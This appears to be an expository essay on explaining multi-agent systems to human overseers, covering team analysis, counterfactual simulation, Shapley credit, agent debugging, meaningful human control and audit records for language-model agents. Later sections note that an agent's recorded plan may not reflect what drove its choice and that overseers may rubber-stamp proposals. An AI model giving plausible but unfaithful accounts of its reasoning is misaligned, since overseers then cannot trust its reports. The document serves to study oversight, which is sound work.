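People who run a group of agents often ask about outcomes that no single agent chose, such as a rescue taking two hours or a robot football team repeatedly losing. One view is that combining the agents' own explanations can answer such questions. The opposing view is that some outcomes arise only from interactions between agents and need an explanation at that level. Piquemal-Baluard and Glize wrote about explanation among several agents in 1992, two years before Johnson described Debrief, an early explainable agent.

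### Two robots at a door

Suppose two rescue robots, A and B, reach a narrow door from opposite sides. Both follow the rule that a robot gives way to any other robot waiting at a door. Each sees the other and waits, so the door stays blocked. If someone asks A why it isn't moving, it replies that B is waiting and that it gives way to waiting robots. B gives the same answer about A. Both answers are faithful, since each robot would drive through if a tester deleted its belief that the other was there.

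Neither answer explains the jam. Giving way is a sensible rule if the other robot does something else:

| | B gives way | B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | Nobody gets through | B gets through, then A |
| A goes first | A gets through, then B | They collide |

The door is blocked because both robots have the same rule and nothing breaks the tie. A programmer could fix this by letting the robot with the lower number go first. But the missing tie-break is not a belief or goal of either robot, so neither can report it.

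Defenders of individual explanations can reply that anyone who hears both agents' answers will notice that A is waiting for B and B for A. Individual reasons can also distinguish outcomes that look the same from outside. For example, a simulated crowd might run out of a building because everyone saw a fire, or because one person ran and the rest followed.

This reply works well for two robots, but less well when the outcome depends on the makeup of a large group. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* cites classic simulations in which mild preferences about neighbours produce segregation, and in which individual thresholds lead to very different levels of participation. Suppose 100 people each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually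 all 100 join. If the second person's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first person protests alone and the other 99 stay at home, although 98 of them have the same threshold as before. Each of the 99 would truthfully explain that they stayed at home because too few others had joined.

Researchers who use such simulations explain a pattern by specifying the agents and how they interact, running the simulation, and checking whether the pattern appears. In newer versions, as *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes, a language model interprets a written description of each agent's rule, so researchers also have to estimate how much the result depends on that interpretation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these agents have the advantage of communicating in ordinary language, and that researchers can read the intermediate steps.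 But even a complete set of readable messages does not show which ones affected the result.

### Analysing a football team from outside

Raines, Tambe and Marsella (2000), in *Automated Assistants to Aid Humans in Understanding Team Behaviors*, presented ISAAC, a program that analyses a team from records of its behaviour. They applied it mainly to RoboCup's simulated football league, in which each team has 11 agents and no central control. Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2004), in *Automated Assistants for Analyzing Team Behaviors*, give a fuller account and object that systems such as Debrief let individual agents explain their actions but cannot analyse a team. ISAAC works at three levels: single actions, interactions between players, and whole games.

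For single actions, ISAAC looks at shots on goal. It learns rules that separate goals from failures, using eight features such as the speed of the ball. It then reverses one condition of a rule at a time and looks up past shots that fit the altered rule. One rule concerned Andhill97, the runner-up in the 1997 tournament:

| Ball speed (metres per time step) | Aim (metres from the centre of the goal) | Goals | Failures |
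|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.37 | Over 6.7 | 0 | 66 |
| Above 2.37 | Over 6.7 | 2 | 7 |
| Below 2.37 | 6.7 or less | 51 | 96 |

Nair and colleagues concluded that the team would gain more from better aim than from harder shots. The team's developer was surprised that the shooting was so poor. A player could have explained why it took any one of those shots, but the weakness was visible only across many shots.

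ISAAC did not replay any shots with a different aim. The more central shots may have succeeded more often because they came from easier positions. Nair and colleagues accept that the patterns are correlations and leave the user to judge whether they are the real reasons.

ISAAC analyzes interactions by examining the last three kicks before each goal. The Windmill Wanderer team scored 17 of its 37 goals when one player made all three kicks, but this pattern also had 27 near misses, attempts that matched those goals until the last kick. Another 9 goals came after a teammate had controlled the ball and passed to the scorer, and this pattern had only 4 near misses. Passing therefore seems to have set up better shots, which no player could have reported from its own decisions.

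For whole games, ISAAC learns rules that link some of 12 statistics to types of result, such as large wins, narrow wins and draws, and writes a short match report from them. Of twenty RoboCup participants surveyed, 75% rated the reports very good. The rules predicted the right type of result for only 39% of new games and came close for another 33%. They also cannot separate causes from symptoms. One rule for large wins includes having the ball more than 52% of the time, but a team may keep the ball because it is already the stronger side.

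### Decisions that depend on other people's preferences

Sometimes the reason for what happens to one person lies in what somebody else wants. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, proposed the explanation of such decisions as a new research area. In one of their examples, a program schedules two teachers who each need the same classroom for four hours:

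| | Prefers | Can also teach | Is given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 10 am to 3 pm | 9 to 10 am, 3 to 4 pm | 12 noon to 4 pm |
| Alice | 10 am to 2 pm | 8 to 10 am | 8 am to 12 noon |

Suppose Alice and Bob teach in the same room, each in a single block, and the only possible timetable keeps Bob there until 4 pm because Alice cannot teach after 2 pm. If Bob asks why he has to stay until 4 pm, explaining the reason would reveal Alice's constraint, which she may not want him to know. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the program should tell him if the two are friends, and whether it should if they have never met. A vaguer answer, such as that no other timetable suited everyone, gives Alice little protection when only she and Bob use the room.

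Fairness makes the problem harder. The timetable gives Bob one hour outside his preferred times and Alice two. Bob might accept it more readily if he knew that, but telling him would reveal still more about Alice.

Kraus and colleagues want programs to learn which explanation will most satisfy a particular person. In their example, Bob and Alice share a taxi, and the driver drops Alice off first. The program could tell Bob that this adds 5 minutes to his trip, that the reverse order would add 15 minutes to Alice's, or that sharing saves him $10. All three statements can be true, but selecting for satisfaction favors omitting whatever would make Bob object. The paper lists truthfulness and concealment among its open ethical questions. It sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

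Two later projects took up parts of that agenda. *Explaining Ridesharing* (Zar, Hazon and Azaria, 2021) addresses how to select explanations that make passengers more satisfied with shared rides. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed Motive Games* points out that most work since 2020 has covered only agents that cooperate. It offers methods for games in which players' interests partly conflict, and reports that people found these methods useful in the strategy game Diplomacy and in a three-player game based on the prisoner's dilemma.

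### Simulating other courses of events

ISAAC could compare only games that teams had played. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, which instead simulates alternatives to explain a self-driving car's decisions in traffic. CEMA needs a probabilistic model that can predict how the traffic might continue from any given moment.

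In one scenario, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows to turn right, and the self-driving car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA goes back to a point before the lane change and runs 100 simulations, in which the other car's destination and route may vary. It then compares the simulations that contain the lane change with those that don't.

CEMA looks for the car's purpose by comparing average rewards, and the largest difference here is in journey time, which is shorter. It looks for causes outside the car by using a statistical model to estimate how well each feature of the traffic predicts the lane change. Suppose the other car slowed down in 60 of 100 simulations. If the self-driving car changed lanes in 54 of those 60 but in only 4 of the other 40, the other car's slowing down would rank high as a cause.

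CEMA's answers agreed with experts' explanations in all four test scenarios. When the researchers added lanes and vehicles to the lane-change scenario until it had 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant, CEMA still found the same main causes. In a survey of 200 people, its explanations scored at least as well as the best ones that other people had written. Trust in self-driving cars was slightly higher among people who had already read explanations. However, only 5 of the 30 explanations for each scenario came from CEMA, so its explanations may have contributed little to the difference.

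CEMA ranks causes by correlation, so it can give high scores to two features that merely occur together, such as braking and being slow. AXIS instead tests possible causes one by one, using a language model that removes vehicles from a simulation or changes what they do. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a similar lane change. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly explained that the other car had made space. With AXIS, it correctly explained that the other car would have slowed the self-driving car down.

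GPT-4.1 had the smallest gain in perceived correctness, 7.7%, from 3.00 to 3.23 on a five-point scale. The researchers also reported AXIS's best-scoring explanation from up to ten rounds of questions, which favours it over a model that explains without any rounds. Predictions of the vehicle's next action became more accurate for two of the five models and less accurate for the other three.

The models also seemed to depend on all drivers being rational and obeying the rules. The researchers never tested what would happen if a driver did not, and the models handled hidden vehicles badly. The researchers tested with at most five vehicles and do not know how the method would scale to many more.

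Both systems take account of other agents, but in these experiments they answered questions about one vehicle. If someone asked AXIS why robot A was waiting at the door, it could remove B, see A drive through, and conclude that B was the reason, as A had already reported. To explain the jam, AXIS would have to make A go first and observe that both robots then got through. Its commands allow this test, but a question about A alone is unlikely to prompt the language model to try it.

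### Dividing the credit

Another approach measures how much each agent contributed to a shared result. One such measure is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is the average change in the result when an agent joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

Suppose two agents are worth 0 alone and 10 together. Whichever agent joins first adds 0, and the other then adds 10. Each agent's share is its average over the two orders, (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.

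Agents in very different teams can have the same share. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) defines the measure of interaction in the last column below. For two agents, it is their joint result minus the sum of what each achieves alone.

| Team | A alone | B alone | Together | Share of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can lift a beam only together | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | +10 |
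| They search separate rooms | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Either can find the only casualty | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | −10 |
| They block a door, with 10 points for each robot that gets through | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

Each agent in the first three teams gets a Shapley value of 5, but losing one agent would lower the first team's score by 10 points, the second's by 5 and the third's by nothing. In the last team, each robot gets 0, the same as a robot that never left the station. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows that this is a general problem when people use Shapley values to explain machine-learning models. The values split the effect of an interaction evenly among the features involved, so the values alone don't show whether there was an interaction.

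In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) applied Shapley values to groups of agents that had learned to cooperate. An exact calculation must consider every possible team, and 30 agents can form more than a billion. They instead chose random teams, ran the game with and without a given agent, and averaged the differences. With 1,000 comparisons per agent, 30 agents would need 60,000 runs.

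Many games do not allow a player to be removed, so the researchers tried three substitutes for removal: having the agent copy another agent's actions, act at random, or do nothing. The choice of substitute can change the result. If B did nothing but still stood at the door, A would keep waiting. Each robot would then seem to be worth 0 alone, and the interaction would change from −20 to 0, which would hide the jam.

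Heuillet and colleagues found that Shapley values estimated agents' average contributions well, but acknowledged that the method cannot explain a single game or action. It could help a developer decide which agent to retrain, but not explain why a door was blocked on a particular occasion. Researchers still use Shapley values to assign credit while agents learn, as in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025).

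### What would decide between the two views

Some newer work starts with a question about the group. When the agents' policies rule out the order of tasks that a user expected, the program in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* explains why. The researchers applied it to four standard problems, one with nine agents, and its explanations significantly improved users' performance and satisfaction. This is good evidence that explanations of groups can be useful, but it does not show that explanations of single agents would have failed.

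In a simulation without chance events, the agents' complete rules, starting positions and surroundings determine everything that happens, so in that sense information about single agents is enough. But agents' explanations are short and leave out most of the rules and every alternative nobody asked about. The practical question is whether people can predict what the group will do from explanations short enough to read.

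An experiment could test this by planting known faults in teams of simulated robots. Some faults would lie in one agent, such as an outdated map, and others in the interaction between agents, such as a missing rule for breaking ties. One group of participants would receive every agent's faithful explanation, a second would receive an explanation of the whole system, and a third would receive both. All three groups would then try to repair the fault and predict the effect of changing one agent. If the first group did as well as the others on interaction faults, even in teams of 50, individual explanations would be enough.

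The protest example suggests a difficult test for that group. Participants would hear 99 people say that too few others had joined, then predict what would happen if one of the 99 joined anyway. The correct answer is that the other 98 would follow.

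## What explanations let human overseers do

Designers make agents explain themselves partly to help people oversee them. Some argue that explanations give people real control, because someone who knows why an agent acts can correct it, while others argue that they may give only the feeling of control. In the BlocksWorld experiment, for example, explanations made players feel better informed but did not make their teams faster.

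Oversight consists of several tasks, and each needs different information:

| Task | What the overseer needs to know | Designs that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fault | Which condition, rule or value led to the wrong action | Replayed decisions, reports of beliefs and goals, causal maps built from logs, split rewards |
| Predict the next action | What the agent intends, and what would change its mind | Announced plans, displays of goals and state, causal models, policies described in words |
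| Decide how much freedom to grant | How the agent behaves when its choice matters, and how often it fails | HIGHLIGHTS clips, after-action reviews |
| Intervene in time | What the agent is about to do, while someone can still stop it | Continuous displays, plans explained before they start |
| Assign responsibility | Who or what caused the outcome, and what each of them knew | Logs, causal maps that cover several agents, justifications by rules |

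The case that explanations give overseers real control is strongest for programmers, who can stop the program, spend hours on an explanation and change the code. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a project page for the agent language GOAL, notes that even the explanations given by the medical system MYCIN were useful mainly to its developers.

### Debugging by asking why

Hindriks (2012) argued in *Debugging is explaining* that finding a fault in an agent is a form of explanation. A programmer usually notices a fault when the agent does something unexpected, and has to explain that behaviour to find the cause. In a rule-based agent with beliefs and goals, the explanation draws on both the beliefs and goals that gave the agent its reasons and the way the program evaluated its rules.

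*Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* points out that the usual debugging method of running the program again works poorly for agents, because a second run often takes a different course and misses the fault. The most common failure, selecting the wrong action, usually has its cause much earlier in the run and in a different part of the code. The paper proposes recording the whole run so that programmers can move backwards through it. Recording could slow an agent enough to change its behaviour, but in the paper's tests the same checks passed and failed with and without recording.

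*Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) gave a formal method for querying such a record. It explains an action by identifying an earlier point where the program could have taken a different path that would have prevented the action. Most actions depend on many such points, so the program gives the nearest one, and the programmer can ask "why?" again to go further back. The chain ends at the goal the programmer originally gave the agent. Programmers can also ask why the agent held a belief, or why it did not do or believe something.

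Winikoff's example uses a single agent in BlocksWorld that has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block. The fault appears after it has delivered the first two:

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 12 | Puts down the yellow block, so that blue becomes the next colour |
| 13–14 | Goes to b3, a blue block, and picks it up |
| 15 | Takes up the goal of delivering again |
| 16 | Goes to b2, another blue block |
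| 17 | Tries to pick up b2 and fails, because it is already holding b3 |
| 18–19 | Carries b3 to the drop zone and puts it down |

The programmer finds the cause in four questions:

1. Why did the agent try to pick up a block at step 17? At step 15 it had selected the plan for fetching a block. The plan's conditions were that b2 was blue, that blue was the next colour and that the agent was not holding b2.
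2. Why didn't it go to the drop zone instead? It did, but only at step 18. The right plan therefore exists, and the programmer suspects that the fetching plan's conditions are wrong or that the plans are in the wrong order.
3. Why did the fetching plan's conditions hold at step 15? Putting down the yellow block at step 12 had made blue the next colour. The agent already knew that b2 was blue, and it was not holding b2.
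4. Why did it believe at step 12 that it was not holding b2? That had been true since the start of the run.

The code checks only whether the agent is holding the block it is about to fetch. This condition never changes, so it is a poor test of whether the agent's hands are free. The programmer realises that the plan should require the agent not to be holding *any* block.

The agent delivered all three blocks in the right order, so it would have passed a test of the final result. The answers led the programmer to the faulty condition but did not identify it as faulty. To recognize the fault, the programmer had to know what the condition was for. Such knowledge is even more important for questions about what an agent did not do, since the reason may be that the designers rejected an alternative without recording it in the program.

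Winikoff implemented the method but did not test it on programmers. The best evidence comes from the Whyline, an earlier tool by Ko and Myers that answers similar questions about ordinary programs. It cut debugging time by a factor of eight for users of the Alice programming language. In Java, novices with the Whyline were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. Winikoff expected agent programmers to benefit substantially too, because chains of cause and effect in agents are hard to follow by hand.

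### One refusal at three levels

Most overseers cannot read plan conditions. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, therefore turn one log into separate accounts for developers, designers and users. Their example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner and enforces a health rule of ten beers a day. One evening it refuses:

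| Level and reader | Account of the event | Reason for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation, for developers | A message from the owner creates the goal `has(owner,beer)`. The program selects a plan with the condition `too_much(beer)`, builds a text and sends it | The condition of the selected plan held |
| Design, for designers | The robot adopts the goal that the owner has a beer, finds no applicable plan, and forms an intention to deal with the failure by telling the owner | The robot intended to handle a failed goal |
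| Domain, for users | The owner asks for a beer, and the robot checks the daily limit and refuses | The request exceeded the daily limit |

Rules connect the levels. For example, "plan selected" and "intention created" in the developers' account together become "new intention" in the designers' account. Similar rules could turn the designers' account into the users' account, but someone would have to write them for each application. The prototype does not yet include the users' level.

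To show how the developers' account helps, Yan and colleagues planted two faults. For the first, they deleted the line that makes the robot open the fridge. The account showed that the action of getting the beer had failed and that the robot had then dropped its goal. It did not include the closed door, because the fridge was outside the agent, so the developer still had to work out that cause. For the second, they deleted the line that updates the robot's belief about its stock after a delivery, so the robot ordered more beer instead of serving what had arrived. The account showed that the robot had selected a plan whose condition was that no beer was available, which pointed directly to the outdated belief.

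The published example also contains a fault that the paper does not discuss. In the code, `too_much(beer)` holds only if the owner has already had *more* than ten beers, so the robot serves an eleventh before it refuses, but it then tells the owner that the rule allows no more than ten. None of the three accounts reveals this mismatch. A developer could find it by looking up the rule behind the condition, but would first need a reason to doubt the condition, such as a count of the beers served.

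The prototype cannot answer "why not" questions, and Yan and colleagues have not tested it on users. It also explains only one agent at a time, so anyone investigating a group has to match up the agents' explanations by hand. In 2026, Yan, Burattini and colleagues address this in *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems* by adding explanations of the organisation that coordinates the agents, the environment they share, and their interactions.

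In one example, a man named Giacomo hires companies by auction to build a house, and an organisation then coordinates the work. If Giacomo asks why the house is late, the explanation for users is that laying the floors took longer than expected. A designer can learn that the organisation obliged company E to lay the floors because of the company's bid in the auction. A developer can see that the deadline was 20 February 2026 and that company E laid the floors on 25 February.

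Company E's beliefs and goals might explain why it was slow, but the obligation and its deadline came from the organisation. This makes the extension useful for assigning responsibility. It could also help explain why the two robots blocked a door by giving way to each other, if their designer had made priority at doors a rule of the organisation. So far, the questions and answers about the house only illustrate what such a system should produce.

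### Too late, too long or without power

Debrief, the Army's after-action reviews and the framework's prototype all explain behaviour after a run has ended, so they can help prevent only later mistakes. An overseer who wants to stop an action needs the explanation in time to intervene.

Suppose a rescue robot is ten seconds away from a staircase that may collapse when it sends a firefighter a message about its route. The firefighter takes three seconds to notice the message, five to read it and four to decide, which is two seconds too many. A message that takes two seconds to read would leave one second to spare. The robot could also stop and wait for approval, but then it would lose time at every decision, and a busy firefighter might start approving its proposals without reading them.

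An overseer who understands a danger in time still needs a command that the robot will obey. Most designs up to 2019 give people information but no new way to act on it. Kasenberg's dialogue system, the extended SAT display and the more recent TEAMS are exceptions, because they are meant to let people correct the agent as well as understand it.

### What research on meaningful human control measures

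People often classify oversight by the overseer's position. A person "in the loop" must authorise each decision, a person "on the loop" intervenes only when necessary, and a person "out of the loop" has in effect given up control once the system is running. But someone who approves every proposal without reading it is still in the loop. Research on meaningful human control is about what else must be true for a person to have real control.

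The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive, and it must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system's abilities, limits and likely effects. Explanations can help with tracing by giving that person this understanding, but they do not make the system respond to the right reasons. For example, a rescue robot that gives no priority to a trapped child will not start doing so because it explains its route.

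Critics object that people who demand meaningful control often don't say what it would look like in practice. Verhagen tried to make it measurable, starting with a focus group of five experts. The resulting method uses objective and subjective indicators to measure traceability, and includes asking people for the reasons behind outcomes. When Verhagen applied it to morally sensitive situations, people preferred to be more involved rather than give the agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision.

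That finding can support either side of the dispute. The explanation strengthened people's control if it made them think harder about a decision they could still change, but if they had no time or power to change it, the explanation would only have made them feel responsible for something the agent did. Questionnaires alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the objective indicators are essential. A direct test would have the agent make a wrong proposal and record whether the person changes the outcome.

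Other studies vary how work is divided between people and agents. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* starts from the premise that agents have no legal position, so people must answer for the results and need control. It compares three team designs in a simulation of medical triage with too little time and too few resources. The designs give the agent different amounts of autonomy, and all include explanations. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) also studies how team design affects control, in triage during a pandemic.

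Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) consider agents that make the less morally sensitive decisions themselves and pass the more sensitive ones to people. This leaves the overseer more time for the decisions that matter most, but it also makes human control depend on the agent's judgement of what is sensitive. If the agent underrates a case's sensitivity, the person may never see it, however good the explanations of the other cases are.

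### A standard record for language-model agents

Agents that run on language models may search databases, call other programs and store notes over many steps before they produce a result. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose that such an agent should produce a standard record with every decision, which they call a Minimal Explanation Packet. Much of it resembles earlier designs:

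| Part of the record | Earlier design that it resembles | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the plan, with the alternatives that the agent rejected | BDI agents' reports of goals, plans and failed conditions | A language model writes its plan as text, and that text may not be what determined the action |
| The inputs, outputs and errors of each tool, and the sources used | The logs behind Tracer and the observer's records in EXPLAIN_MAS | The record covers outside programs as well as agents |
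| The rules that the decision triggered, and any differences between groups of people | Justifications by rules | The record notes that a rule applied but does not work out what would have happened otherwise |
| Links between the records of several agents | Causal maps that connect agents through their messages | The links also include tools and documents |
| Separate views for users, developers, auditors, regulators and other affected people | The three levels of Yan and colleagues | Auditors and regulators receive their own versions |
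| Digital signatures, timestamps and codes that reveal later changes | None | An auditor can check that nobody has altered the record |

The signatures are an advance for assigning responsibility, since a log is poor evidence if the agent's owner can edit it afterwards. But they prove only that the record is unchanged. The agent could still have recorded a plausible plan that had no effect on its choice. An auditor could check for this by rerunning the decision with changes, as Debrief does. The proposal includes replay, but mainly to let auditors reproduce what happened.

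Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* that their framework could also cover language-model agents, with a level that describes them in terms of beliefs and goals. This would make the explanations easier to read, but someone would have to show that the beliefs and goals in them correspond to what the model computed.

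The packet also comes with a program that checks each result before the system releases it. The record must be signed and unaltered, the agent's actions must agree closely enough with its plan, and any difference between groups must be below a set limit. If a check fails, the program blocks the result, alerts a person and tries to undo what the agent did. Raza and colleagues have not tested the packet or its checks in a working system.

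These checks run on a record of steps the agent has already taken. They could hold back a wrong answer to a research question, but undoing the agent's work would not retrieve a confidential file it had already sent to a stranger. To prevent that, the system would have to check each risky step before the agent takes it and give a person enough time to refuse.
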